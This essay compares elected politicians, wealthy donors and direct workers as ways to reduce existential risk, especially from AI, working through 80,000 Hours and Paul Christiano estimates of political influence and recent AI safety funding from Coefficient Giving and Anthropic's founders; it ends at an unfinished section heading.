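# Can a politician do more than a wealthy donor to reduce existential risk?

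## The question and the three ways to act on it

People who want to lower the chance that humanity dies out, or collapses and never recovers, can seek elected office, give money, or take a job related to these risks. It is hard to determine which option does the most good. Comparing a politician with a rich donor is the hardest part because they hold different kinds of power.

The US federal government has a budget of over $7 trillion, according to *US electoral politics*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Divided evenly among the 535 members of Congress, that is about $13 billion a year each. Each member also has a vote on every federal law, but none can spend any of the budget alone. A donor with £10 million has far less money but complete control of it, and could give it all this week to a research group that most legislators have never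 heard of.

People who worry about existential risk have long argued over how much politics matters to reducing it. *The mind-killer*, an early blog post, argued that almost anything useful requires changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people, and therefore involves politics. When someone asked in 2012, *Any existential risk angles to the US presidential election?*, one person replied by asking which administration was less likely to raise taxes on Peter Thiel, an investor who was then giving money to AI safety research. On that view, a president could help most with AI by leaving a donor with more money to give.

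### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Alignment Forum's reference entry *Existential risk* includes permanent global totalitarianism, under which many people might survive. Most of the concern is about dangers that people create. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points to nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (which could produce engineered pandemics) and advanced AI. Asteroids are the best-known natural source. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6 in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord put the risk at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from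 engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. These figures are one person's judgements and can't be checked against past cases, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) raises doubts about the total. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, mentioned the 1 in 6 figure in a speech in Melbourne.

The estimates also change over time. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about four years after the book, Ord judged that existential risk from climate change had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen. He also described an AI race that had spread from a few laboratories to the world's largest companies. RAND (2024), a US research institute, assessed six hazards for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND found that the overall risk of global catastrophe had been increasing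 and would probably continue to increase over the next decade, though not from asteroids or supervolcanoes.

Congress had chosen those six hazards by law. The law's definitions, reproduced by AEI, a Washington think tank, limit "existential" to outcomes that end in extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's usage. The law is also a small example of what politicians can do in office, since a donor could have paid for a similar study but could not have required the federal government to conduct one.

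AI accounts for the largest share of Ord's total, so much of the argument about money concerns AI safety research organisations. These are charities, university groups, companies or public bodies that study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Whether a politician can get public money to one of them is a good test of the limits of political power.

### Three comparisons that people run together

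Someone who asks whether a politician can do more than a donor may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The simplest comparison is between a sitting politician and an existing wealthy donor. Both already have their power, so the odds of winning a seat or making a fortune don't matter. An advocate with time for only one meeting needs this comparison to decide whether to meet the senator or the billionaire.

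A graduate choosing a career holds neither a seat nor a fortune, so she faces a different problem. She can run for office and quite possibly lose. She can earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* adds that the job should itself be neutral or mildly good and should pay more than she would otherwise have earned. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* recounts that John Wesley preached a version of this in the 18th century, and that Friedrich Engels worked in textile management partly to keep Karl Marx writing. Her third option is direct work, which means working on the risk itself through safety research, policy advice, grantmaking or a post in government, for example.

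Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, has tried two of these. On 80,000 Hours' figures, someone in Kaufman's position at Google could earn $250,000 and give away half, nearly covering the salaries of two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. In 2022 Kaufman left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and now expects to do more good through the work than through donations. 80,000 Hours suggests choosing between the two by asking the organisation whether it would rather have you on the staff or receive, say, $30,000 a year from you. A would-be candidate has no one to ask, so she has to multiply a guess at her chance of winning by a guess at what the seat would let her do. 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* used roughly this method to calculate an expected influence over £7.5 million to £75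 million of public spending for one favoured group of British graduates.

A wealthy person may also consider running for office. She already has a donor's power, so her choice depends on how much a seat would add and what the campaign would cost. If she loses, the money she spent will have funded no research and led to no legislation. She could instead back a candidate who shares her views.

The role that can do more to reduce existential risk may not be the better one to pursue. A sitting senator might do far more than a billionaire while politics is still a poor choice for nearly everyone who tries it. Or a billionaire might do more than a senator, but a fortune might be so much harder to acquire than a seat that an ambitious graduate should still run for office.

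### Leverage, counterfactual impact and marginal value

These comparisons need a way to measure impact. Leverage is how much money or policy a person moves for each unit of their own money, time or political support. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* defines it more loosely as the value of the resources a person can put toward the solutions they choose. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person had not acted. Marginal value is the good done by the next pound, dollar or person added, rather than the average good done by those already there.

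In an invented case, a legislator persuades colleagues to move £1 million, 1% of a £100 million research budget, to a laboratory that works on AI safety. If the money did a third as much good per pound in its old use, the old programme loses the equivalent of about £333,000 of laboratory funding, and the net gain is about £667,000. 80,000 Hours makes the same allowance, counting two-thirds of the apparent benefit as real if a shift triples the value of some spending. A donor who gives the laboratory £1 million that would otherwise have bought a second house can count the whole amount, because no other good cause loses funding.

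So far the donor is ahead, but has spent the full £1 million. The legislator has used some favours and staff time but none of her own money, and she still has a seat when the next budget comes round. If the transfer survives for three annual budgets, it is worth £2 million.

Both figures can shrink once we account for what would have happened anyway. If the legislator's rival at the last election would have moved £400,000 to the same laboratory, she is responsible only for the other £600,000, and her net gain drops to £400,000 a year. Suppose the donor's million sat in a foundation that was always going to give it to charity, and the next charity on the list does a third as much good per pound. The gift then adds £667,000, the same as the legislator's net gain before accounting for her rival. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* similarly argues that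 total giving stays roughly constant as a share of the economy, so £1,000 that a fundraiser raises for one charity has probably come from another.

The right size for this discount depends on who would otherwise have had the job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that charity staff should worry about it most, because the next applicant probably wants the same things they do. The next-best candidate for a banking job would probably give away less of the pay, and the next-best candidate for a seat in parliament could have very different values. This strengthens the case for both donors and politicians. But a politician who beats a better candidate may pass several good laws and still leave the world worse off. 80,000 Hours compares this to a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives a patient, but damages the patient's spine.

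The marginal value of funding falls as the laboratory starts to run out of good uses for money. Suppose the first million hires researchers who are ready to start, and a second million in the same year does half as much good per pound. A donor who arrives second adds £500,000 worth of good. A legislator who arrives second adds only £167,000, because the programme that lost the money would have done £333,000 worth of work with it. Public money taken from a useful programme therefore has to do more good at the laboratory than a donation would to produce the same net benefit.

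The graduate can use the same figures. If she has one chance in ten of winning that seat, and the seat is worth £400,000 a year after allowing for the rival, she should count £40,000 for each year of the term. An engineer who gives the laboratory £40,000 a year matches that. If her odds were one in three, the engineer would have to give about £133,000 a year.

A comparison in pounds leaves out much of what politicians do, including making laws. 80,000 Hours limited its estimate to money because money is much easier to count, and suggested that other kinds of influence need a separate estimate of how far regulation can shift private behaviour. If the best way to reduce the danger from AI is a rule that every developer must follow, the donor's lead in the example is weak evidence that the donor can do more.

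### What each of them controls

A legislator's formal powers are to vote, introduce bills, set budgets and, in some chambers, confirm appointments. An elected executive appoints people and directs departments. Both also have a platform, and 80,000 Hours notes that even a member with no hope of passing a bill can lobby colleagues and speak to the public. It also points out that only governments can create and enforce regulation or make a treaty about AI with China. However, party leaders hand out committee seats and floor time partly by seniority and loyalty, and a US representative may spend hours each day raising money for the next campaign.

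A donor controls grants and political gifts, and can act quickly because nobody else has to agree. If the evidence changes, the donor can quickly move from pandemics to AI, whereas a politician who has campaigned on one issue may find it awkward to drop. Money may also be unusually effective on this subject. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, a critic of the donors concerned, argues that few interest groups form around dangers that seem decades away, so those willing to spend can have an outsized influence on public debate and policy. But donors are also free to leave. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord recounts that when it pulled out, experts had to find other careers just as the risk was rising.

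Someone in direct work contributes skill and advice, and often determines how a policy turns out in practice. EA Forum (2021) notes that this work can be in a government body or a company as well as at a charity. Some of these jobs come close to political power. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of senior US officials oversee budgets of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and spending one of the larger budgets a couple of percent better would be worth millions. However, officials who oversee a budget may not be free to redirect it.

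A better illustration is Frances Kelsey, who held no elected office and had no fortune. She joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and, a month later, had to review the drug thalidomide. The manufacturer pressed for approval, but she insisted on more tests. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, 17 of them in the United States. But Kelsey could hold the drug back only because legislators had already given the agency the power to refuse it.

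For a sitting politician and an existing donor, the comparison depends on how much one office-holder changes a law or budget, whether public money can reach a chosen AI safety research organisation, and whether either person can achieve much without the other. For someone still choosing a path, it also depends on the odds of winning office, how money affects those odds, and how much good they would do by spending the same years in a well-paid job or direct work.

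## The case for elected office

People who favour elected office usually start by pointing out that politicians can pass laws and donors can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, makes the most demanding version of this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He expects AI far smarter than people to kill everyone, and thinks a ban on building it would help only if it held everywhere, since a data centre in Iceland could produce the fatal system as easily as one in California. His organisation has drafted a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If diplomacy failed, the signatories would have to be ready to use conventional airstrikes against a data centre that broke the ban.

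In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) replied that a law like this needs legislators who want it. Many people who worry about AI seem to expect politicians to change their minds on their own after an alarming demonstration or a wave of lost jobs. Kuperman thinks Congress is too slow for that. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and a plurality has wanted to end the embargo on Cuba since 1999, yet both the federal ban and the embargo were still in force when he wrote in April 2026. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but Congress waited until 2016 to give the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it, and the agency took until 2024 to ban the chrysotile form. AI regulation also faces a rich lobby, which by Kuperman's account has pledged billions of dollars to elections. He concludes that people should put less effort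 into persuading politicians and more into replacing them. His candidate for president is Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and one of the largest donors to AI safety work.

One commenter responded with a hypothetical election. Plan A, persuasion, gives whichever ordinary candidate wins a 10% chance of accepting a treaty. Plan B gives a sympathetic outsider a 1% chance of winning and doesn't change the other candidates' positions. On those numbers, Plan A is ten times better. Kuperman replied that people can pursue both plans, and that politicians won't take Plan A seriously until something like Plan B shows them that voters care. His point about publicity is fair, but a long-shot campaign also uses staff and money that could have gone into persuasion. His examples don't show that winning office is necessary either. If marijuana reform stalls because no incumbent fears losing a seat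 over it, a few credible challengers might be enough to change that, even if none of them won.

Yudkowsky's own experience also somewhat supports Plan A. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that an AI built abroad could kill people just as easily. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He holds no office, but he thinks it plausible that his comment had some effect.

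### Uncontested seats and scarce expertise

Most political work on AI is less drastic than a worldwide ban, and 80,000 Hours argues in its 2026 guide to US electoral politics that it matters who holds a legislative seat there too. Its main example is Scott Wiener, a California state senator from a safely Democratic district, who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047. Another Democrat in his seat would probably have worked on something else, or might have opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

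The example also shows why a state seat might be worth having. California spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the leading AI companies are concentrated there. Companies often find it easier to follow one large market's strict rules everywhere than to vary their practices by location. This is called the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on global standards. A state legislator could therefore affect how a company behaves well outside the state.

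Some of these seats attract few candidates. In 2024, six candidates for the California state assembly had no opponent in the primary, and one of them had no opponent in the general election either. 80,000 Hours attributes the shortage to the job, which involves stress, travel and asking people for money. The average US state legislator also earns less than $45,000. 80,000 Hours' *Party politics*, an older review that deals mainly with Britain, argues that politics puts off people who want power or recognition for themselves, because most who enter it never get much of either. For a group of altruists, the attempt may still be worthwhile if twenty try and one becomes a minister who does an enormous amount of good, even though the other nineteen would have had better careers elsewhere.

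However, an uncontested seat isn't necessarily winnable. 80,000 Hours accepts that some incumbents run unopposed because they are popular or well funded. Even in 2026, when nearly a quarter of Congress was not returning, only 11 House members lost primaries, according to the Associated Press' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*.

80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10% of House members in recent years had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a newcomer with deep knowledge of AI would probably be the only one in the chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and a geologist among 541 members, or about 3%. By contrast, 31% of representatives and 47% of senators had practised law. In Britain, too, few senior politicians studied science. Pflanz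 (2026), in *The higher education backgrounds of Andy Burnham's new Cabinet*, found that only one of the 28 people in or attending the Cabinet took a first degree in a science subject.

Jay Obernolte is an example of how expertise can help a politician. He is a Republican representative from a safe seat in California who has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. The House put him in charge of its bipartisan AI task force, a job that a typical Republican who could have won his primary almost certainly wouldn't have got.

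Congress gained more scientists in November 2026. *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (Kim, 2026), a Korean report on the new members, names a mathematician, a biologist and a chemical engineer among those elected to the House for the first time. Several doctors won as well. NPR's *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* (2026) reports that 314 Action, a group that recruits scientists to run as Democrats, put more than $30 million into dozens of candidates, 48 of them physicians. An epidemiologist in the Senate could be very useful on pandemics. But none of these newcomers made a career in AI, the risk that Ord ranks highest, so Congress lacks expertise on it almost as much as before.

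80,000 Hours also tells its readers that they have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace, because they know more about AI and engineered pandemics. This is the weakest part of the case, because someone can know about a risk without being able to pass a law about it. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a winner's impact "could be negative".

### Putting a price on a political career

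The 80,000 Hours estimate of a political career's value in public money dates from 2014. Its author, Paul Christiano, now better known for his AI safety research, was answering a student on Oxford's philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) degree, which has produced many British politicians.

Christiano first estimated the influence of PPE graduates as a group. They made up about 5% of MPs and 20% to 25% of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. If ordinary MPs and senior ministers each hold about half the influence, the graduates' share is roughly 15%, and he used 1/6. About 200 British students take the degree each year, and a fifth to a third of them intend to make a career in politics, which leaves 40 to 70 serious contenders. He assumed 50 and divided the 1/6 equally among them, which gave each committed graduate 1/300 of the influence that MPs and ministers have.

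Christiano next estimated how much of public spending MPs and ministers steer. He started with all of it and halved it three times, attributing half of all influence over policy to voters, half of what happens inside party politics to people other than MPs, and half of policymaking to bureaucrats, regulators and international bodies. That leaves MPs and ministers with 1/8. He halved this again because civil servants have a lot of leeway in how they spend even a narrow budget line. Public spending in 2013 was £720 billion, and 1/16 of that is £45 billion a year.

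The whole calculation is:

1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 × £720 billion = £150 million

The £150 million covers an entire career, although the formula contains only one year's budget. MPs influence many budgets over their careers, but Oxford also produces a new group of PPE graduates every year. Over 30 years, 30 groups of graduates share 30 budgets, so the number of years cancels out.

On Christiano's percentages, about six PPE graduates sit in the Cabinet at any one time. If each stays for four years, one or two new ones join each year, and a committed graduate's chance of being one of them is about 3%. If they stayed for only two years, twice as many would serve, but each would have half as long in office. The £150 million therefore already accounts for the many graduates who try and never win office, and most of it comes from a small chance of reaching the Cabinet.

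### The discounts, and what they do to one named organisation

Christiano thought that a pound of political influence was worth much less than a pound in a philanthropist's account, and he applied two discounts.

A politician whose colleagues share her aims can work with them and keep all her influence. If few people share her aims, she has to bargain for support, and later governments may drop whatever she achieved. Christiano guessed that she might then lose half her influence to poor coordination with current colleagues and half of the rest to poor coordination with future ones, leaving 1/4.

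The other discount is for specific aims. Politicians get many of their results slowly, by setting precedents and changing what their colleagues consider normal, and this influence is hard to direct at a single project. Christiano therefore counted half of a politician's influence for someone with a broad aim, such as a larger welfare state or more use of evidence in government, but only 1/5 for someone who wants a grant for a particular laboratory. He guessed that half to two-thirds of a politician's influence takes effect after she has left office, and that half of the rest works through social effects too broad to aim at one project. That leaves between 1/6 and 1/4, from which he chose 1/5.

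Funding one named AI safety research organisation runs into both problems, because few other politicians care about it and a gradual change in opinion won't pay its staff. Multiplying 1/4 by 1/5 gives 1/20, which reduces the £150 million to £7.5 million. For a politician with broad and popular aims, the figure falls only by half, to £75 million. The top of the range therefore applies to someone promoting, say, evidence-based policy, and the bottom applies to anyone who hopes to fund a favourite research group.

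We still have to subtract the good that the money would have done in its old use. If a pound does three times as much good at the laboratory as in the programme that lost the money, £7.5 million becomes £5 million. If it does ten times as much good, the figure is £6.75 million, and if it does only a quarter more, the figure is £1.5 million.

Very few people have a PPE degree from Oxford, so Christiano repeated the exercise for all Oxford and Cambridge graduates. He attributed a third of the influence among MPs and ministers to them and divided it among 8,000 students a year. The raw figure falls to £1.875 million each, or between £93,750 and £937,500 after the discounts. Most of those students never try to enter politics, and he guessed that allowing for this would raise the estimate at least tenfold, which gives a committed graduate of either university roughly £1 million to £10 million.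 He thought the figure would be higher for somebody who had already done well in student politics, and close to zero for many others.

Christiano concluded that politics could compete with the best-paid careers for someone like the PPE student, and might be clearly ahead once law-making and advocacy are counted. Spread over a 40-year career, his £7.5 million total is £187,500 a year, which a successful banker could give away. For the wider Oxbridge group, the low-end £1 million is £25,000 a year, which many well-paid professionals could give. On these numbers, a committed Oxbridge graduate whose only aim is to fund one organisation has little reason to prefer politics. The case for politics is much stronger for someone with broader aims or exceptional prospects.

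### What the model implies for people already in office

Christiano was advising a student and didn't say what a sitting politician is worth, so the estimates here use his assumptions but are not his. MPs and ministers share £45 billion a year. Splitting half of that among the 650 MPs gives each about £35 million, and splitting the other half among a Cabinet of about 25 gives each minister £900 million. These figures are annual, unlike the graduate's £150 million, and they don't account for the odds of getting in.

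The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026) forecasts that the British public sector will spend £1,449 billion in 2026–27, about twice the 2013 figure. Using this forecast raises the estimate of the committed PPE graduate's raw influence over a career from £150 million to £302 million. After discounts, the new estimate is between £15 million and £151 million. The table repeats the calculation for people in office, using the 28 people who now sit in or attend Cabinet.

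| Influence per year | Before discounts | Broad, popular aim | One named organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP, 2013 spending | £35 million | £17 million | £1.7 million |
| Cabinet minister, 2013 spending | £900 million | £450 million | £45 million |
| MP, 2026–27 spending | £70 million | £35 million | £3.5 million |
| Cabinet minister, 2026–27 spending | £1.6 billion | £810 million | £81 million |

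Much of the increase is inflation, which has also reduced the value of the donor's money, so a politician today isn't twice as powerful as one in 2013. A donor would now have to give about £3.5 million a year to match a backbencher on one named organisation, and about £81 million to match a Cabinet minister.

The last column assumes that the politician puts all her influence into this one cause and none into her constituents' hospital, her party's programme or keeping her seat, so it is not a forecast. If a backbencher puts a tenth of her influence into AI safety, her £3.5 million becomes £350,000. The equal split is also unrealistic, since a chancellor has far more say over spending than the Welsh secretary. But the table does show that the answer depends heavily on rank. A minister's figure is more than twenty times a backbencher's, so it makes little sense to compare a politician with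 a donor without specifying the politician's rank.

### How far to trust the numbers

The PPE graduates' share of the Cabinet is still within the range that Christiano used. Pflanz counts six of them among the 28 people in or attending the Cabinet, or 21%, including the minister for AI. The Oxbridge share varies more. It was 32% in Gordon Brown's last Cabinet, 69% in the coalition's and 54% in Andy Burnham's. Among MPs elected in 2024 it was only 20%, according to the Sutton Trust's *Parliamentary Privilege* (2024). The average of 54% and 20% is 37%, close to the 1/3 in the original calculation.

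A high share doesn't prove that the degree, or the ambition to enter politics, causes the success. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear how much of the correlation is causal and how much comes from the most motivated people choosing these courses. An average over 50 committed graduates may also be a poor guide to the prospects of one who dislikes meeting strangers.

The halvings are much less reliable than the counts of graduates. Christiano found no academic consensus on how much influence MPs and ministers have over policy, and he based his guess on a textbook, the news and a few political memoirs. If each of the four halves in the calculation were really a third, the £150 million would fall to about £30 million, and if each were two-thirds, it would rise to £474 million. That is a sixteenfold range, and few people could say with confidence which of these figures is closest. The discounts for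 unusual and specific aims are also judgement calls.

Christiano put the error in the £7.5 million estimate at a factor of ten or more, so a true value anywhere from £750,000 to £75 million would be unsurprising. He described his inputs as conservative, but also expected the estimate to fall with further study. That expectation seems the better guide, because the estimate was surprisingly high and was based on the degree course with the most striking record.

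It may also be wrong to count the whole budget. Of this year's £1,449 billion, £353 billion goes on welfare payments and £124 billion on debt interest, and ministers can't redirect either to research. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects departments to spend £555 billion on day-to-day costs, plus about 70% of the £171 billion for capital investment. Counting only that £675 billion reduces the PPE graduate's raw influence to about £141 million, slightly below Christiano's starting figure. Even this money is fairly hard to change from year to year, because the 2025 Spending Review fixed departments' day-to-day limits up to 2028–29.

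Christiano would reply that the constraints on politicians also increase the effect of any change they do make. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning about influence in politics* (2014), a set of research notes behind the estimate, describes an imaginary country where each government can depart only slightly from what the last one did. This limits a new government, but the changes it does make will bind its successors, so the two effects roughly cancel. Similarly, a party member can't easily defy the party line, but if she manages to move it, everyone else has to follow. On this reasoning, one politician among a hundred has about 1% of their combined influence, however complicated the process. The exception is pressure from outside politics, which takes influence away from politicians and gives it to whoever applies the pressure.

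That answer is reasonable for a permanent change in how Britain funds research, but much less reassuring to anyone who thinks the danger from AI will arrive soon. The average first-term US representative in January 2025 was 50 years old, according to the Congressional Research Service, and 70% of the House had previously held some other elected office. A graduate of 22 who follows a typical path may have little influence before the 2050s, and the precedents she sets would take effect later still. 80,000 Hours still recommends electoral politics to people who expect transformative AI soon, because elections happen every year or two and a person can join a campaign within months. That advice suits someone who is ready to run now or wants to help a candidate, but it doesn't help the graduate, because most of her £7.5 million depends on a Cabinet job decades away.

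The same figures can also justify advising governments instead of running for office. Niel Bowerman, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, cited Christiano's estimate and the trillion-dollar budgets of rich countries as a reason for policy work by a group that included Toby Ord. The group advised governments without having to win seats. Christiano had attributed only an eighth of the influence over policy to MPs and ministers.

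### Law-making and the trouble with shares

The largest omission is law-making, where the argument for office began. Christiano suggested that almost the same analysis might work for regulation, with the value of a year's laws in place of the budget. The PPE graduate's career would then be worth 1/4,800 of the value of a year of British law-making. Suppose a year of good AI law reduced existential risk as much as giving £10 billion to AI safety research organisations. Her share would be about £2 million, or £1 million after the discount for a broad and popular aim. For her discounted share to match the £7.5 million, a year of law-making would have to do as much good as £72 billion of such funding. Someone with Yudkowsky's view of the danger would find that easy to believe, but law-making adds little to the graduate's case for anyone who expects British rules to have a modest effect on companies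 based mainly in California.

Laws, unlike money, also probably can't be divided into shares. If a politician moves £1 million to a laboratory, the laboratory can hire people with it, whatever happens to the rest of the budget. But a bill that gets 49 votes out of 100 changes nothing. 80,000 Hours recognises the problem and answers that we rarely know in advance how a vote will go. A bill might need 51 votes in a chamber of 100. If the other members will supply anywhere from 40 to 60 votes, with every total equally likely, one more supporter has about a 5% chance of deciding the result, well above her 1% share. If the others will supply only about five votes, her own vote is worth nothing, and she can affect the result only by persuading others.

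A strict worldwide limit on AI looks more like the bill with five votes. Kuperman himself doesn't expect politicians to support one soon without heavy pressure from voters. But 80,000 Hours expects early supporters of a cause to have more influence than later ones. They can take the best opportunities first, trade votes on matters they care less about, and persuade colleagues who have never thought about the subject.

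But partial success is worth much less if Yudkowsky is right. He thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would delay the disaster slightly and save nobody in the end. A politician who brings a full ban 1% closer would then have done nothing useful unless others bring it the rest of the way. If weaker laws also reduce the risk, for instance by making companies test their systems or report accidents, she can achieve something without a worldwide majority. Treating her influence as a share of the total is then much easier to defend.

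## The case for being a donor

A donor can fund an organisation without first winning an election or a majority vote. Christiano's two discounts, which don't apply to donors, leave a politician with a twentieth of her influence when she wants to fund one named organisation. On these figures, she would use up £20 million of her influence over public spending to get a laboratory £1 million, which a donor could send directly.

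Donors can also provide money quickly. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away his Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An MP who wanted to fund Tsimerman this year would probably have to take the money from another programme, because the government has already set its departments' budgets.

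Donors can fund projects that sound odd. In 2019 some students connected to a Stanford group on existential risk wanted to run a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, as a side project with no permanent staff. Coefficient Giving granted it $250,000, and it became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, tells this story in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where he also admits that he was initially sceptical that his colleagues' AI work was as important as they thought. They made the grants anyway, whereas in a legislature sceptical colleagues could have voted against the spending. But Berger chose his examples from the successes, so they don't show how many strange early grants failed.

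Many donors also give up some control. Coefficient invites people who can give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* A donor who accepts saves a lot of work, but a Coefficient grantmaker then picks the laboratory.

### How much money there is

Coefficient has increased its AI safety funding faster than most government programmes could grow, and faster than its director, Berger, expected. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. In March 2026, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations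 instead. Coefficient's biosecurity grants also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 before the year ended.

Some of these commitments cover several years, so the groups will spend much of the money after 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a three-year renewal of $68 million. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

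Far larger sums may come from the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) covered the pledge in January, when Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, making the pledge worth about $21 billion. By March, Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

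The listing gave the shares a public price and set a date when their owners can begin to sell, but most of the promises haven't yet been turned into money. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait up to a year for most of theirs. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The share price also moves a lot. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the pledge's value from about $131 billion to about $118 billion.

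Anthropic also matches the shares that employees pledge to donate, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. It has put another 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The table lists these sums alongside money that people can already spend or have already committed to a recipient.

| Money | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledged, but revocable |
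| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Pledged; mostly unsellable until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Pledged in shares |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Set aside; no timetable for grants |
| Employee share sale, February 2026 | Up to $6 billion | Liquid, but the sellers can keep it |
| Coefficient's AI safety commitments, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Granted, some of it over several years |

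AI safety groups can base their plans only on the money in the last row. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The first $500,000 of a separate commitment to Bay Area nonprofits went to recipients including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

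But even a small part of this wealth would matter. If 1% of the founders' $112 billion reached AI safety groups in a single year, it would roughly match what Coefficient expected to commit to them in 2026.

### Three donors and a backbencher

On the updated version of Christiano's figures, a British backbencher who uses a tenth of her influence on AI safety can move about £350,000 a year to one named organisation. The next table compares three donors with her, assuming $1.30 to the pound.

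| Donor | Gift | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid professional | £50,000 a year | A seventh of a backbencher |
| AI company employee | $3 million once (£2.3 million) | One backbencher for nearly 7 years |
| The same employee with a three-for-one match | $12 million once (£9.2 million) | One backbencher for 26 years |
| Billionaire foundation | $1 billion a year (£770 million) | 2,200 backbenchers |

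The professional's donations look small in this comparison, but they total £2 million over a 40-year career, and she doesn't risk losing an election. Her £50,000 a year is about $65,000, so she could have paid for the first MATS grant with less than four years of donations. However, she would have had to find MATS when it was a side project run by students.

Someone who joined the right company early can now realistically give several million dollars. Even in 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, it let staff who had been there for two years sell up to $2 million of shares each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic's match makes a $3 million gift look four times as large, but the extra $9 million may not all be additional. If Anthropic would otherwise have given those shares away through its own fund, the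 employee has only changed who receives them.

The foundation's £770 million is more than three times what all 650 MPs could move at £350,000 each. If all 650 agreed, however, the discounts would no longer apply, and they could vote the laboratories any amount. A Cabinet minister who used her influence for nothing else could move £810 million a year for a broad and popular aim, but only £81 million for one organisation.

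The foundation's money has other good uses, which reduces the net benefit. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient, together with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Coefficient has historically tried to divide its budget so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one cause as in another. If it succeeds, moving one more dollar from malaria to AI safety gains almost nothing. This discount barely applies to the professional's £50,000, which she would otherwise have spent on herself.

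### What another pound can do

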